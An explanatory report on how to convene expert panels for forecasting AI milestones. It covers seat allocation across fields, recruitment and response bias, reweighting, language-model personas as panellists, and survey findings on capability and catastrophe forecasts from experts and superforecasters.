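Forecast dates for capability and deployment can be decades apart. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. They attribute the 69-year gap to the need for economic deployment as well as capability. Wording probably accounts for some of the gap, since they also note that different phrasings of the same definition can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years. A convener who asks only about "human-level AI" can't tell which of these events the panellists have in mind.

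The multiplication gives too low a probability if the milestone can happen without the condition. Some hospitals might be so short of radiologists that they adopt a system that has never matched one in a trial. If there is a 10% chance that 100 hospitals do this when the capability hasn't arrived, the convener has to add 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04, which brings the total to 22%.

Multiplying the two panels' probabilities also fails if the panels have different systems in mind. The machine learning panel might count a trial at one research hospital, while the radiologists assume a system that works on every scanner in the country. The radiologists' 30% then applies to a more capable system than the machine learning panel's 60%, so the product is too high. Both panels need the same written definition of the system.

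Timing causes a similar error. Suppose the 60% consists of a 30% chance that the capability arrives by 2030 and a 30% chance that it arrives between 2031 and 2033. Hospitals would have at least five years to act in the early case but as few as two in the late one, so the chance of deployment might be 50% in the early case and 10% in the late one. The correct total is still 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 18%. But a panel that imagines only the early case will say 50%, and the convener will report 0.60 × 0.50 = 30%. It is safer to ask the deployment panel about each arrival period separately.

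Panellists can also forget the condition and describe hospitals as they are today. If AI can read every CT scan by 2033, it will probably have been proven in other parts of medicine too, and regulators may have become used to it. An estimate based on today's reluctance would then be too low, and so would the product.

Each additional necessary part lowers the probability that the whole holds. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked through a fragment of an argument that an AI system was safe to deploy. All seven components of the fragment had to hold, so 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each. A milestone forecast with five necessary steps, each at 80%, comes to only 33%. That figure may be right if every step is necessary, but it will be too low if the convener has missed an alternative route.

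A small mixed panel can check the product of the separate estimates by estimating the overall probability directly. If the panel estimates 35% when the product is 18%, one of the parts is probably wrong or missing, and the panellists' reasons may show which.

### One mixed panel or one panel per field

The convener can put each field in a separate panel even when everyone answers the same question. Khodyakov and colleagues base the choice between separate and mixed panels on the study's purpose. Separate panels show what each group agrees on and where the groups conflict, while a mixed panel shows whether the groups can reach a consensus.

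Okoli and Pawlowski chose separate panels for academics, practitioners, government officials and staff of non-governmental organisations. They expected each group to reach agreement more easily because its members would think alike. Such agreement is weak evidence that a forecast is correct, because people with the same training may agree on the same mistake.

But in their design, all the experts would first list the important factors together, because varied groups tend to produce more ideas, and then split into panels to choose and rank them. Groeneveld, Vennekens and colleagues (2019) used this design in *Non-cognitive abilities of exceptional software engineers* to ask which non-technical skills the best programmers need. They recruited 14 technical experts, 12 business experts and 10 academics. The full group listed 55 skills, and each panel then chose and ranked its own selection from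 that list.

The academics' top choice was the ability to understand and engage with the people involved in a project. Six academics had picked it at the selection stage, but no technical or business expert had. In a single panel of 36, the 26 people from industry might easily have outvoted the academics, and nobody reading the final ranking would have known that the groups disagreed. Groeneveld and colleagues collected opinions about skills, so their study can't show which panel was right. But in a milestone forecast, the majority could outweigh a minority field's probability estimates in the same way, and readers wouldn't know those estimates had differed.

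Separate panels have a serious disadvantage for forecasting. If a radiologist knows why a system that looks impressive would fail in an emergency department, the machine learning panel may never hear about it. In the OECD project, sometimes only one or a few experts knew of a system that could do a task, so the organisers added a three-hour online meeting to share this information. They also found that some apparent disagreement came from different readings of the task, since some experts had imagined a system built for the specific set of questions and others had imagined one with a broad underlying ability.

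For most milestones, a reasonable compromise is to mix the fields while panellists settle definitions and list reasons, but collect the first probabilities separately by field. The convener can then share every field's reasons with the whole panel. This records what each field thought before it heard from the others.

### Equal or proportional seats

Khodyakov and colleagues advise conveners of mixed panels to represent the different groups equally and to watch who drops out, so that the balance lasts through every round. An alternative is to give each field seats in proportion to its size.

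A field's size has little to do with how much its knowledge matters to a milestone question. If one field has 9,000 researchers and another has 1,000, a panel of 20 with proportional seats has 18 people from the larger field and two from the smaller. Those two might hold the decisive facts about how systems fail, and if both leave, the panel loses that knowledge. Proportional seats make sense for describing what a whole population of researchers believes, but a survey of a random sample would do that better.

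Giving each field equal seats avoids this, but the division then depends on how the convener draws the boundaries between fields. A convener who splits machine learning into two fields, language models and image recognition, doubles its seats without appearing to favour it. Equal seats can also give too much weight to a field that barely bears on the question. Three hardware specialists on an 18-person CT panel would be too many if computing costs hardly matter.

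Giving each field a seat does not guarantee a range of views either. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI. A convener who fills six machine learning seats from one laboratory, or from one side of a well-known dispute, may get less variety than the list of fields suggests. Groeneveld and colleagues limited this risk by inviting no more than four experts from any one company or university.

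The best starting point is to give each field whose knowledge could change the forecast the same number of seats, and to state the reason for any exception. The division of seats can change the panel's median substantially, so the convener should fix and publish it before seeing anyone's probability. Filling those seats may require many more invitations in some fields than in others. Groeneveld and colleagues invited 80 academics to get 10, but 35 technical experts to get 14.

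### How many panellists

The right panel size depends mainly on how the panellists will communicate. Khodyakov and colleagues give typical sizes for three formats, and Okoli and Pawlowski recommend a size for each panel in a study with several.

| Format | Number of panellists | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion in person | 9–18 | Khodyakov and colleagues |
| Online, with a discussion board | 40–60 | Khodyakov and colleagues |
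| Online, without discussion | Up to hundreds | Khodyakov and colleagues |
| One panel per group | 10–18 in each | Okoli and Pawlowski |

These figures reflect how many people can hold a useful discussion. Okoli and Pawlowski say that the size of a Delphi panel doesn't depend on statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect. So eighteen panellists may be enough for a good discussion but too few for a reliable comparison between fields.

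A panel should be larger if it covers more fields or is likely to lose more members. Khodyakov and colleagues say it isn't rare for half the panellists or more to leave. If an 18-person panel has three seats for each of six fields, and each person has an independent 50% chance of leaving, any given field has a one in eight chance of losing all its members. The chance that at least one field loses all its members is about 55%. With six seats per field, that falls to about 9%.

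Adding more experts of the same kind may change the result little. The OECD project usually worked with 10 to 15 computer scientists, and Baret and colleagues concluded from the wider literature and their own trials that a smaller group produces much the same combined result as a larger one. Their own evidence is limited, because their attempt at a large group produced only 33 completed surveys, 15 of them from graduate students. But the conclusion is plausible when all the panellists read the same research. A convener with money for ten more panellists should probably look first for experts from a field the panel lacks.

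### Running the panel twice

Khodyakov and colleagues note that Delphi studies are often criticised because a different set of panellists may produce a different result. They suggest testing this by recruiting one pool of people, randomly assigning them to two panels, and running both at the same time with the same procedure.

When the experts come from several fields, the convener should split them into two panels by drawing lots within each field, so that both panels have the same mix. Suppose 32 people are split into two panels of 16, and individual first-round forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The panels' averages would then differ by more than 14 points by chance alone only about one time in twenty.

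Comparing the two panels becomes more useful after the feedback rounds. If each panel has narrowed to within five points of its own median, but one has settled near 20% and the other near 40%, the strong agreement within each panel is little evidence about the milestone. Either panel's results alone would have misled readers.

A close match between the two panels is less informative than it looks, because both come from the same pool. If the convener's contacts are all optimists, two random halves will be optimistic too. Testing the choice of people, as well as the effect of the random split, would require a second team to fill in its own worksheet and recruit its own panel. That costs far more, but for an important forecast it may be more useful than doubling the size of the original panel.

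### A panel on quantum computers

A long-running survey outside AI shows how a convener can narrow the question enough for one panel. Most internet security depends on encryption that ordinary computers can't break in any practical amount of time but that a powerful enough quantum computer could break. Since 2019, the Global Risk Institute and the company evolutionQ have asked experts when such a quantum computer will exist. This is a repeated survey rather than a Delphi study, but its conveners must also decide which experts to ask.

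Mosca and Piani surveyed 26 experts for the latest edition of their report, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*. PostQuantum (2026), a site about quantum security, describes the experts as an international group from universities and industry. The experts put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer at 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen.

*Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* explains how the previous edition calculated those ranges. Each expert picked a range of likelihoods for each period. The low figure is an average based on a cautious reading of the experts' answers, and the high figure uses the upper ends of the ranges they picked. For the ten-year period, the figures were about 19% and 34%. The gap between them partly reflects how wide the answer options were, so it isn't a margin of error or a measure of how much the experts disagreed.

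Whether a bank's data is at risk depends not only on when a quantum computer can break its encryption, but also on how long the data must stay secret and how long the bank will take to change its encryption, since an attacker can copy encrypted files now and break them later. Global Risk Institute's *2023 Quantum Threat Timeline Report* asks experts about the computer and leaves the other two estimates to each organisation. A bank that needs five years to switch, and whose records must then stay secret for another eight, is exposed if the computer arrives within 13 years. The probability of that lies between the report's ten-year and fifteen-year figures. Quantum physicists couldn't have supplied the bank's two estimates, and the bank's staff probably couldn't have estimated when the computer will arrive.

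As the panel shrank from 37 experts in the 2023 edition to 32 in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* and 26 in the latest, its high estimate for ten years rose from 31% to 34% and then to 49%. Technical progress may well explain the increase, but a change in who answers can also raise the average. As an extreme case, suppose six sceptics who averaged 5% had left the 32-person panel and nobody else had joined or changed their mind. The average would have risen from 34% to about 41%, nearly half of the latest increase. Comparing only the people who answered in both years would separate the two explanations.

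The convener's interests also matter. Mosca co-founded and runs evolutionQ, which sells protection against quantum attacks, and Piani works there. This is a strong reason to publish how they built the list of experts. It doesn't show that they picked alarmists, and their knowledge of the field presumably helped them find good experts.

### Language models as panellists

A convener may be tempted to give a hard-to-fill seat to a language model told to answer as, say, a health economist. Barrett and colleagues built a whole panel this way. They ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave each one a role from a list of 40, such as macroeconomist, policy analyst or futurist, so ten roles appeared twice.

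The copies went through up to five Delphi rounds for each event, stopping early if the standard deviation of their probabilities fell below 10 percentage points. Barrett and colleagues raised the model's randomness setting to get a variety of views. For the final figure, they gave more weight to copies whose answers changed least between rounds. This weighting penalises a panellist who changes a bad forecast after reading a good argument.

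Barrett and colleagues tested the simulated panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The questions all appeared after the model's training data ended and had known answers by the time of the test. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters. Barrett and colleagues think the comparison was unfair to the model, since the forecasters could follow the news until each question closed.

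A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 35% of the events in a set happen, for example, a forecaster who says 35% every time is perfectly calibrated. The simulated panel's probabilities were less extreme than those on Metaculus, so its advantage may have come from caution. The panel also tended to be wrong more often when the copies' answers varied more, so their disagreement may be informative, though this result fell just short of statistical significance.

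None of this shows that the roles added independent knowledge. To show that, Barrett and colleagues would have needed to compare their panel with 50 copies that had no roles, or with several different models. A role might lead a model to use facts it would otherwise leave out. But every copy was trained on the same data, so the "economist" and the "policy analyst" are likely to share gaps and mistakes. Newer models would probably forecast better than GPT-4o-mini, but 50 copies of a better model would still have this problem.

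Mixing models from different companies may help, but their errors may not be independent. Sarma and colleagues used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to draft most of their report, with people checking the text. The checkers found outdated facts and references to papers that didn't exist. They saw no sign that the errors were skewed in one direction, but stayed alert to blind spots the models might share.

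A simulated panellist is also least useful where expertise is thinnest. A convener wants an engineer from a leading AI company partly for the company's unpublished results, which a model trained on public text can't supply. Language models could still help a convener spot missing rows in the worksheet or draft objections for human panellists to judge. If they also give probabilities, the convener should report them separately and state that the human seat is unfilled.

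## How are panellists found, and who declines?

After dividing the seats between fields, a convener lists the people to invite, which is called the sampling frame. Most of them will usually decline or ignore the email. The panel can become unbalanced even before anyone drops out between rounds, because the list may leave out people who know something useful, and the people who accept may think differently from those who don't.

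### Where the names come from

Conference papers are the easiest place to find machine learning researchers, since they list their authors and often email addresses. Everyone found this way has done research recently. But, like any search of publications, this method misses engineers who don't publish, and it doesn't distinguish a student who ran one experiment from a professor who has led a laboratory for twenty years.

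A citation ranking identifies prominent researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains how the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, recruited 339 experts to answer questions about AI roughly once a month. One of the institute's lists ranked AI researchers by citations. The topics searched included machine learning for finding mineral deposits and for earthquake warnings, so a highly cited researcher might know little about the systems in a milestone question. Older researchers have also had more time to accumulate citations. To reach younger people, the team ranked early- and mid-career researchers separately, by citations per year, and added lead authors of the papers that reviewers had rated highest at two conferences.

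Researchers can use staff lists to find people who never publish, but only if employers make the names public. Murphy and colleagues wanted 550 technical staff from AI companies that had raised at least $500 million, but could identify only 370. Crunchbase, the business database they used, had no contact details for three of the ten companies that had raised the most. A company that doesn't name its staff may well withhold its results too, so the list may miss people at the companies outsiders know least about. Think tanks usually name their researchers online, so the team could draw five people at random from each.

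Professional networks are easy to use, and people tend to answer someone they know. But these contacts, and anyone they refer, may all belong to one school of thought. To avoid this, Murphy and colleagues sensibly asked people to name two experts they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. Referrals produced 172 more invitees, though people can only name opponents they have heard of.

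Open self-nomination, which Saeri and colleagues used for part of their AI risk panel, can reach people who appear on nobody's list. But it probably attracts those who care about the subject more than their colleagues do, and the convener has no response rate to check.

### How unequal acceptance moves the forecast

In the earlier invented example, every machine learning researcher gave a milestone a 20% chance and every AI safety researcher gave it 60%. Suppose the convener invites everyone in both fields, 1,000 machine learning researchers and 100 safety researchers. Half of the safety researchers accept, because the future of AI is close to their daily work, but only 10% of the machine learning researchers do.

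The panel has 100 machine learning researchers and 50 safety researchers. Safety researchers were 9% of the people invited but are 33% of the panel. The mean forecasts are:

Everyone invited: (1,000 × 20% + 100 × 60%) ÷ 1,100 = 23.6%

Everyone who accepted: (100 × 20% + 50 × 60%) ÷ 150 = 33.3%

The forecast has risen by almost ten points, though nobody changed their mind and the convener treated everyone alike.

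The size of the distortion depends on the ratio between the acceptance rates. Safety researchers were five times as likely to accept, so there was one for every ten machine learning researchers among those invited but one for every two on the panel. If 5% of safety researchers and 1% of machine learning researchers had accepted, the panel would have had only 15 members but the same mean. If both rates had been 10%, the mean would have stayed at 23.6% even with nine in ten people declining. The response rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a panel is biased.

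The same thing can happen within a field, where a convener who checks only how many people came from each field would miss it. Suppose half of the machine learning researchers say 10% and the other half say 30%, so their average is still 20%. If 5% of the first group and 15% of the second accept, the convener again gets 100 people, but their average is 25%.

### Writing to every conference author

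AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues since 2016. The surveys, though not Delphi studies, show how many people respond when researchers write to almost everyone on a long list. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 survey. The team collected about 21,800 names from papers published the year before at five conferences and in one journal, and found email addresses for 92% of them. After the team removed addresses that failed, 18,459 remained, and 2,778 people responded (15%). The 2022 survey, which used a smaller list covering two of the conferences, had a 17% response rate.

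The team tried hard to get an ordinary cross-section of researchers. They first offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. Many more people in the paid group responded, so the team offered everyone $50 for a survey they expected to take about 16 minutes. They also sent at least four reminders. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, because a more specific description might have attracted people with strong opinions about, for instance, human extinction. But the emails linked to earlier editions of the survey and named some of the researchers, so this precaution was incomplete.

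Grace and colleagues found no sign of strong participation bias, and most of the groups they compared responded at similar rates. Only 3,270 people opened the survey, so about 97% of those who didn't respond never saw a question. The questions can't have put these people off, though the topic or the sender might have.

Only 7.6% of the respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. Grace and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the survey didn't mainly attract people with an ideological interest in the subject. It also means most of these AI experts had no special expertise on the timing question. Such a sample suits a convener who wants typical machine learning researchers, but people who have studied the milestone would have to be sought separately.

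*Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found clearer differences between respondents and non-respondents. The team wrote to all 2,652 authors from two 2018 conferences. Of these, 524 (20%) responded, but only 296 (11%) gave usable forecasts. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, and they had lower h-indexes, a measure that combines how much researchers publish with how often others cite them. Zhang and colleagues didn't think the bias was large enough to be a concern. But a shortage of company researchers could matter more for a question about what the largest companies will build than for a general survey.

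They also wrote again to the 352 people who had answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey, and 84 replied. Of these, 14% had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply. Researchers with Asian first degrees tend to expect human-level AI sooner, so losing them should make the average date later. The 49 people whose answers the team could match had given a later date in 2016 than the full sample, 2062 instead of 2058. With so few people, that difference could easily be chance, and the link between degree and response was no longer statistically significant once the team took other characteristics into account. Characteristics like this are still worth checking, because they may affect both who answers and what they say.

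AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 edition as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 edition had 2,778 respondents. The drop to 1,580 could mean that the team invited fewer people or that more of those invited declined, and only the second would be a reason to worry about who was missing.

### The institute's panel of 339

The Forecasting Research Institute had a harder task than AI Impacts, because it wanted prominent people to keep answering every month. It looked for them in computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy organisations, and expanded its first lists when too few people joined. By Murphy and colleagues' count, 96 of the 881 people on the full policy list completed at least one survey (11%), but only 57 of the 1,640 on the industry list did (3.5%). Computer scientists and economists were in between,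 at about 8.5% each. Superforecasters were much easier to recruit. The institute invited 67 through the company that maintains a list of them, and ended up with 60.

Money doesn't seem to explain these differences. The institute paid experts about $167 per survey, or $2,000 for a full year, and superforecasters half as much. A well-paid engineer may not care about $167, or may worry about revealing something confidential. Several panellists skipped individual questions because they had inside information, so the people who knew most about a question sometimes didn't answer it.

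Murphy and colleagues compared the people on their initial lists with those who answered the first survey. They then weighted the answers so that the respondents more closely matched the initial lists.

| Characteristic | Initial lists | Respondents | Respondents after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |
| Average years of experience | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
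| Works at a top AI laboratory | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Has ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |

The age and experience gaps are small, and the top-cited computer scientists who responded averaged nearly as many citations as those invited (120,000 against 148,000). The last two rows are more worrying. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use money and effort where they do the most good, and many of its supporters prioritise AI safety. If the initial lists resemble everyone the institute invited, people with ties to the movement were about 2.4 times as likely to respond as people without them. People at top laboratories were only about 0.4 times as likely as everyone else.

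Some of the first gap may come from how it was measured. Murphy and colleagues counted people who identified themselves as close to effective altruism, and may have been more likely to know this about people who joined. The sponsor may also have contributed. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, helped fund this panel and the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and invitees who knew and liked its work may have been more willing to take part.

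### What a convener can do about it

A quota is the simplest remedy when acceptance rates differ between fields. The convener fixes the number of seats for each field and keeps inviting people until they are full. If 10% of machine learning researchers and 50% of safety researchers accept, filling 12 seats for each group takes about 120 and 24 invitations respectively. The convener needs to know each candidate's field in advance and have enough candidates in every field. But a quota can't correct selection within a field. If the machine learning researchers who accept expect the milestone sooner than those who decline, filling all 12 seats won't remove that bias.

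Murphy and colleagues did something similar for think tanks. They invited 20 more researchers from each organisation where 10% or fewer of invitees had responded, and ten more where between 10% and 20% had. This should make those organisations better represented, but it may also bring in more of the unusual people there who like answering surveys.

Payment raises response rates, as the AI Impacts trial showed, but it reduces bias only if it persuades people who would otherwise not take part. In the invented example, a payment that doubled both acceptance rates would double the size of the panel but leave it one-third safety researchers. The convener therefore needs to test the payment separately in each field. A fee that attracts students may do nothing for senior engineers, who may care more about a short questionnaire or a promise of anonymity.

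The convener can also compare early responders with late ones. People who answer only after the third reminder almost didn't answer, so they may resemble those who never did. Suppose that 40 machine learning and 40 safety researchers accept straight away, and another 60 and 10 accept after reminders. The mean forecast is 40% in the early group, about 26% in the late group and about 22% among the people who declined. The convener can't see the last figure, but might guess from the drop between the first two that it is lower still. This comparison requires the convener to record when each person accepted and to collect a forecast before showing any feedback. The guess will be wrong if those who never reply have different reasons from those who reply late, such as an employer who forbids it.

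Conveners most often correct an unbalanced panel after the fact by reweighting the answers. They divide each group's share of the people invited by its share of the panel, then multiply each member's answer by the result. In the invented example, a machine learning researcher gets a weight of 90.9 ÷ 66.7 = 1.36, and a safety researcher gets 9.1 ÷ 33.3 = 0.27. The weighted mean is 23.6%, the same as the mean for everyone invited.

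To match several characteristics at once, Murphy and colleagues used raking, a method from opinion polling. They adjusted the weights to match the lists on one characteristic, then on the next, and repeated the cycle because each adjustment slightly upsets the earlier ones. On the typical question, raking didn't move the experts' median forecast. The largest shift was 0.38 standard deviations, which would be nearly eight points if the forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 points.

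This is only partly reassuring, because a median can hide a change in the balance of a panel. In the invented example, the median is 20% both before and after reweighting, while the mean falls by almost ten points. Reweighting also assumes that the people who answered can stand in for similar people who didn't. If the machine learning researchers who accept give an average forecast of 25%, but the average across their whole field is 20%, the reweighted mean is 28.2% instead of 23.6%. In an 18-member Delphi panel, the only panellist from a top laboratory might get a weight of more than two, which would more than double the influence of that person's mistakes.

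### Reweighting to a field of unknown size

To reweight by field, the convener has to know how large each field is. The convener can roughly count machine learning researchers from conference papers, but AI safety has no such obvious boundary. Some people who work on it publish at machine learning conferences and have ordinary research posts at AI companies. Others work at think tanks or post their research online without submitting it to a journal. One person may count anyone who tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour as a safety researcher, while another may include only those who study how to keep very capable systems under human control.

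The choice of definition can change the forecast substantially. In the invented example, the reweighted mean is 23.6% if there are 100 safety researchers for every 1,000 machine learning researchers. If a looser definition raises that number to 300, the same answers from the same 150 people give a mean of 29.2%. In practice, the looser definition would also move some panellists from one group to the other, changing each group's average.

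Murphy and colleagues faced a version of this problem when measuring affiliation with effective altruism. They deliberately defined affiliation broadly, to include anyone whose employer had received funding linked to the movement and anyone whose work focused on AI safety. They describe the resulting 14% as an upper bound. A safety researcher who dislikes effective altruism would therefore have counted as affiliated and received a lower weight along with the movement's supporters.

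A broad definition does little harm if it inflates a group's share of the list and its share of the panel in the same proportion, because the weight depends on the ratio between them. The weight is less reliable when the two shares come from different definitions. A convener might estimate the size of the safety field by counting staff at safety organisations, but let panellists describe their own field. A machine learning researcher who ticks "AI safety" on the form would then be counted as a safety expert on the panel but left out of the estimate of the field's size.

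The institute gave each of the four expert communities a quarter of the total weight, so it didn't need to count their members. This reduced the influence of policy experts, who were 34% of its respondents, and increased that of industry experts, who were 20%. Equal weights don't estimate what everyone on the lists thinks, and they depend on where the convener draws the boundaries between communities, just as equal seats do. A convener who prefers to weight by size can publish the result for several plausible sizes of the disputed field.

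## Do machine learning and AI safety researchers forecast differently?

In the invented example, machine learning and safety researchers were 40 points apart, so the division of seats decided the forecast. The real gap between the two fields is much harder to determine, because most surveys group AI experts by employer, discipline or conference, which leaves safety researchers scattered among several groups. These surveys suggest that the groups give similar forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but disagree more about whether it will cause a catastrophe.

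### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an early survey that shows this pattern. The survey covered four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. One group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and another had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with broad, human-like ability. The other two were members of a Greek association of published AI researchers and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

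Müller and Bostrom asked people when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then told people to assume that such a machine existed and to estimate how likely it was that a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within another 30 years. Under the same assumption, people also estimated the likelihood of each of five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (an existential catastrophe).

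| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI | Median chance of far better AI within 30 years after that | Mean chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |

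The AGI group expected human-level AI only slightly sooner than the others, but they expected it to have much larger consequences. The median dates are within ten years of one another, which is very little compared with the spread inside each group. But the AGI group gave an extremely bad outcome four times the probability that the Greek researchers did. It also gave 28% to an extremely good outcome, so it put just over half of its probability on the two extremes combined, compared with 28% for the most-cited authors.

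Müller and Bostrom see a divide between two "theoretical" groups and two "technical" ones. The "theoretical" label doesn't fit the AGI group, since Müller and Bostrom also write that the vast majority of its members do technical work. Its members shared the belief that AI research should aim for general intelligence. None of the four groups consisted of safety researchers, so the survey shows only that experts can agree on a date and still disagree about risk.

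### Forecasts of what AI will do

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel offers a more recent and larger comparison. Its experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's post *Introducing LEAP*. In the panel's first three surveys in 2025, they forecast outcomes such as AI's scores on mathematics tests and its share of American electricity use.

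Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of groups on every forecast where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. At the threshold they used, chance alone would produce about 20. The excess is less surprising than it would be if the comparisons were independent, because the same people answered related questions about several dates. Murphy and colleagues reasonably conclude that the groups largely expect similar futures.

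The comparison could have missed small differences. For example, if individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the averages of two groups of 70 people would need to be about 8 points apart for the difference to be statistically significant. The comparison would very likely have detected a gap as large as the 40 points in the invented example.

Individual experts still disagreed a great deal. On many questions, panellists gave a range as well as a central forecast, so Murphy and colleagues could separate each person's own uncertainty from the disagreement between people. For example, if two panellists expect AI to assist with 20% and 40% of work hours, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, the variance from their own uncertainty and the variance between their central forecasts are both 100, so each accounts for half the total. In the real panel, 51% of the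 variation came from disagreement between forecasters and 49% from their own uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found no evidence that the experts' fields explained the disagreement.

One milestone question asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that all categories of experts gave broadly similar answers, with an overall median of 60%. But a quarter of the experts said 30% or less and another quarter said 81% or more. A convener who balanced the four fields could still have ended up with mostly optimists or mostly sceptics.

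None of this shows whether machine learning and safety researchers forecast differently, because the panel has no group for safety researchers. A safety researcher at a university may count as a computer scientist, one at an AI company as an industry expert, and one at a think tank as a policy researcher. If the safety researchers in every group expected faster progress than their colleagues, the four medians could still match. The institute could check for a difference by asking its panellists whether they work on safety and comparing the forecasts of those who do with the forecasts of those who don't.

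Superforecasters and experts also gave similar forecasts of progress. Their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of cases, and where they differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress. Excluding ties, a randomly chosen expert would expect faster progress than a randomly chosen superforecaster about 55% of the time. Some of the larger gaps concerned adoption. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. But superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 45% of new drug sales by 2040, compared with the experts' 25%.

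The two groups were close on AGI as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the spring 2026 survey, both groups gave a median probability of 80% that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Someone with the median expert's views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, not 50%, because they give it a 20% chance of not arriving this century.

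### Forecasts of catastrophe

Experts and superforecasters were much further apart in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, and other threats. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The institute rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

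By the end, the AI experts' median probability that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 12%, compared with about 2% for the superforecasters. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and about 0.4%. The AI experts' median was roughly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction.

The tournament's AI experts had different jobs, so the results don't compare machine learning researchers with safety researchers. They do show that replacing some AI experts with superforecasters might barely change a capability forecast but greatly lower the forecast probability of extinction.

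The order was reversed when the question used a milder definition of harm. In May and June 2026, panellists estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives medians of 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. The experts were different from those in 2022, so the reversal could be due to the change of people as well as the change of question. Still, the 2022 gap was about the most extreme outcomes, so it would be wrong to say that experts are simply more worried about AI than generalists are.

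AI safety researchers may be even more worried. *Experts are highly concerned*, an explainer on AI risk, cites a survey in which researchers on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) gave a median probability of 30% for existential disaster from misaligned AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey of conference and journal authors, the median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. The two surveys used different wording and recruited people in different ways, so part of the 25-point gap may have nothing to do with field.

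### Pace or consequences?

If experts roughly agree on when AI will reach a given ability, their disagreement about risk must come mainly from what they expect to happen afterwards. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by asking economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public about the American economy in 2030 and 2050.

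Each participant gave the probability that AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Participants then forecast economic growth and other outcomes in each scenario and overall. Karger and colleagues could then tell whether two people disagreed about how fast AI would improve or about what it would do to the economy.

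Suppose two economists both expect 2% growth unless AI progress is rapid, and 3% if it is. One gives rapid progress a 20% chance and the other 60%. Their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 2.6%, so their disagreement about AI's pace creates a gap of 0.4 points. Now suppose they both give rapid progress a 40% chance and still expect 2% growth without it, but one expects 2.5% growth with it and the other 6%. Their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 3.6%, a gap more than three times as large, even though they agree about AI's pace.

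The experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes was mostly of this second kind. The differences between groups were also small compared with those within each group, and all five groups had a median forecast of 2.5% annual growth. As with Müller and Bostrom's groups, people could agree on AI's abilities and still expect very different consequences. But the economic study doesn't have a separate group of safety researchers either, and disagreement about growth may have different causes from disagreement about catastrophe.

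The wording of a milestone matters even before a convener chooses the panel, because it determines how many of the beliefs that divide experts affect their forecasts. Forecasting whether an AI system will cause a major disaster by 2035 involves all of those beliefs, while forecasting whether one will pass a given test by then leaves most of them out.

### A direct comparison with very few people

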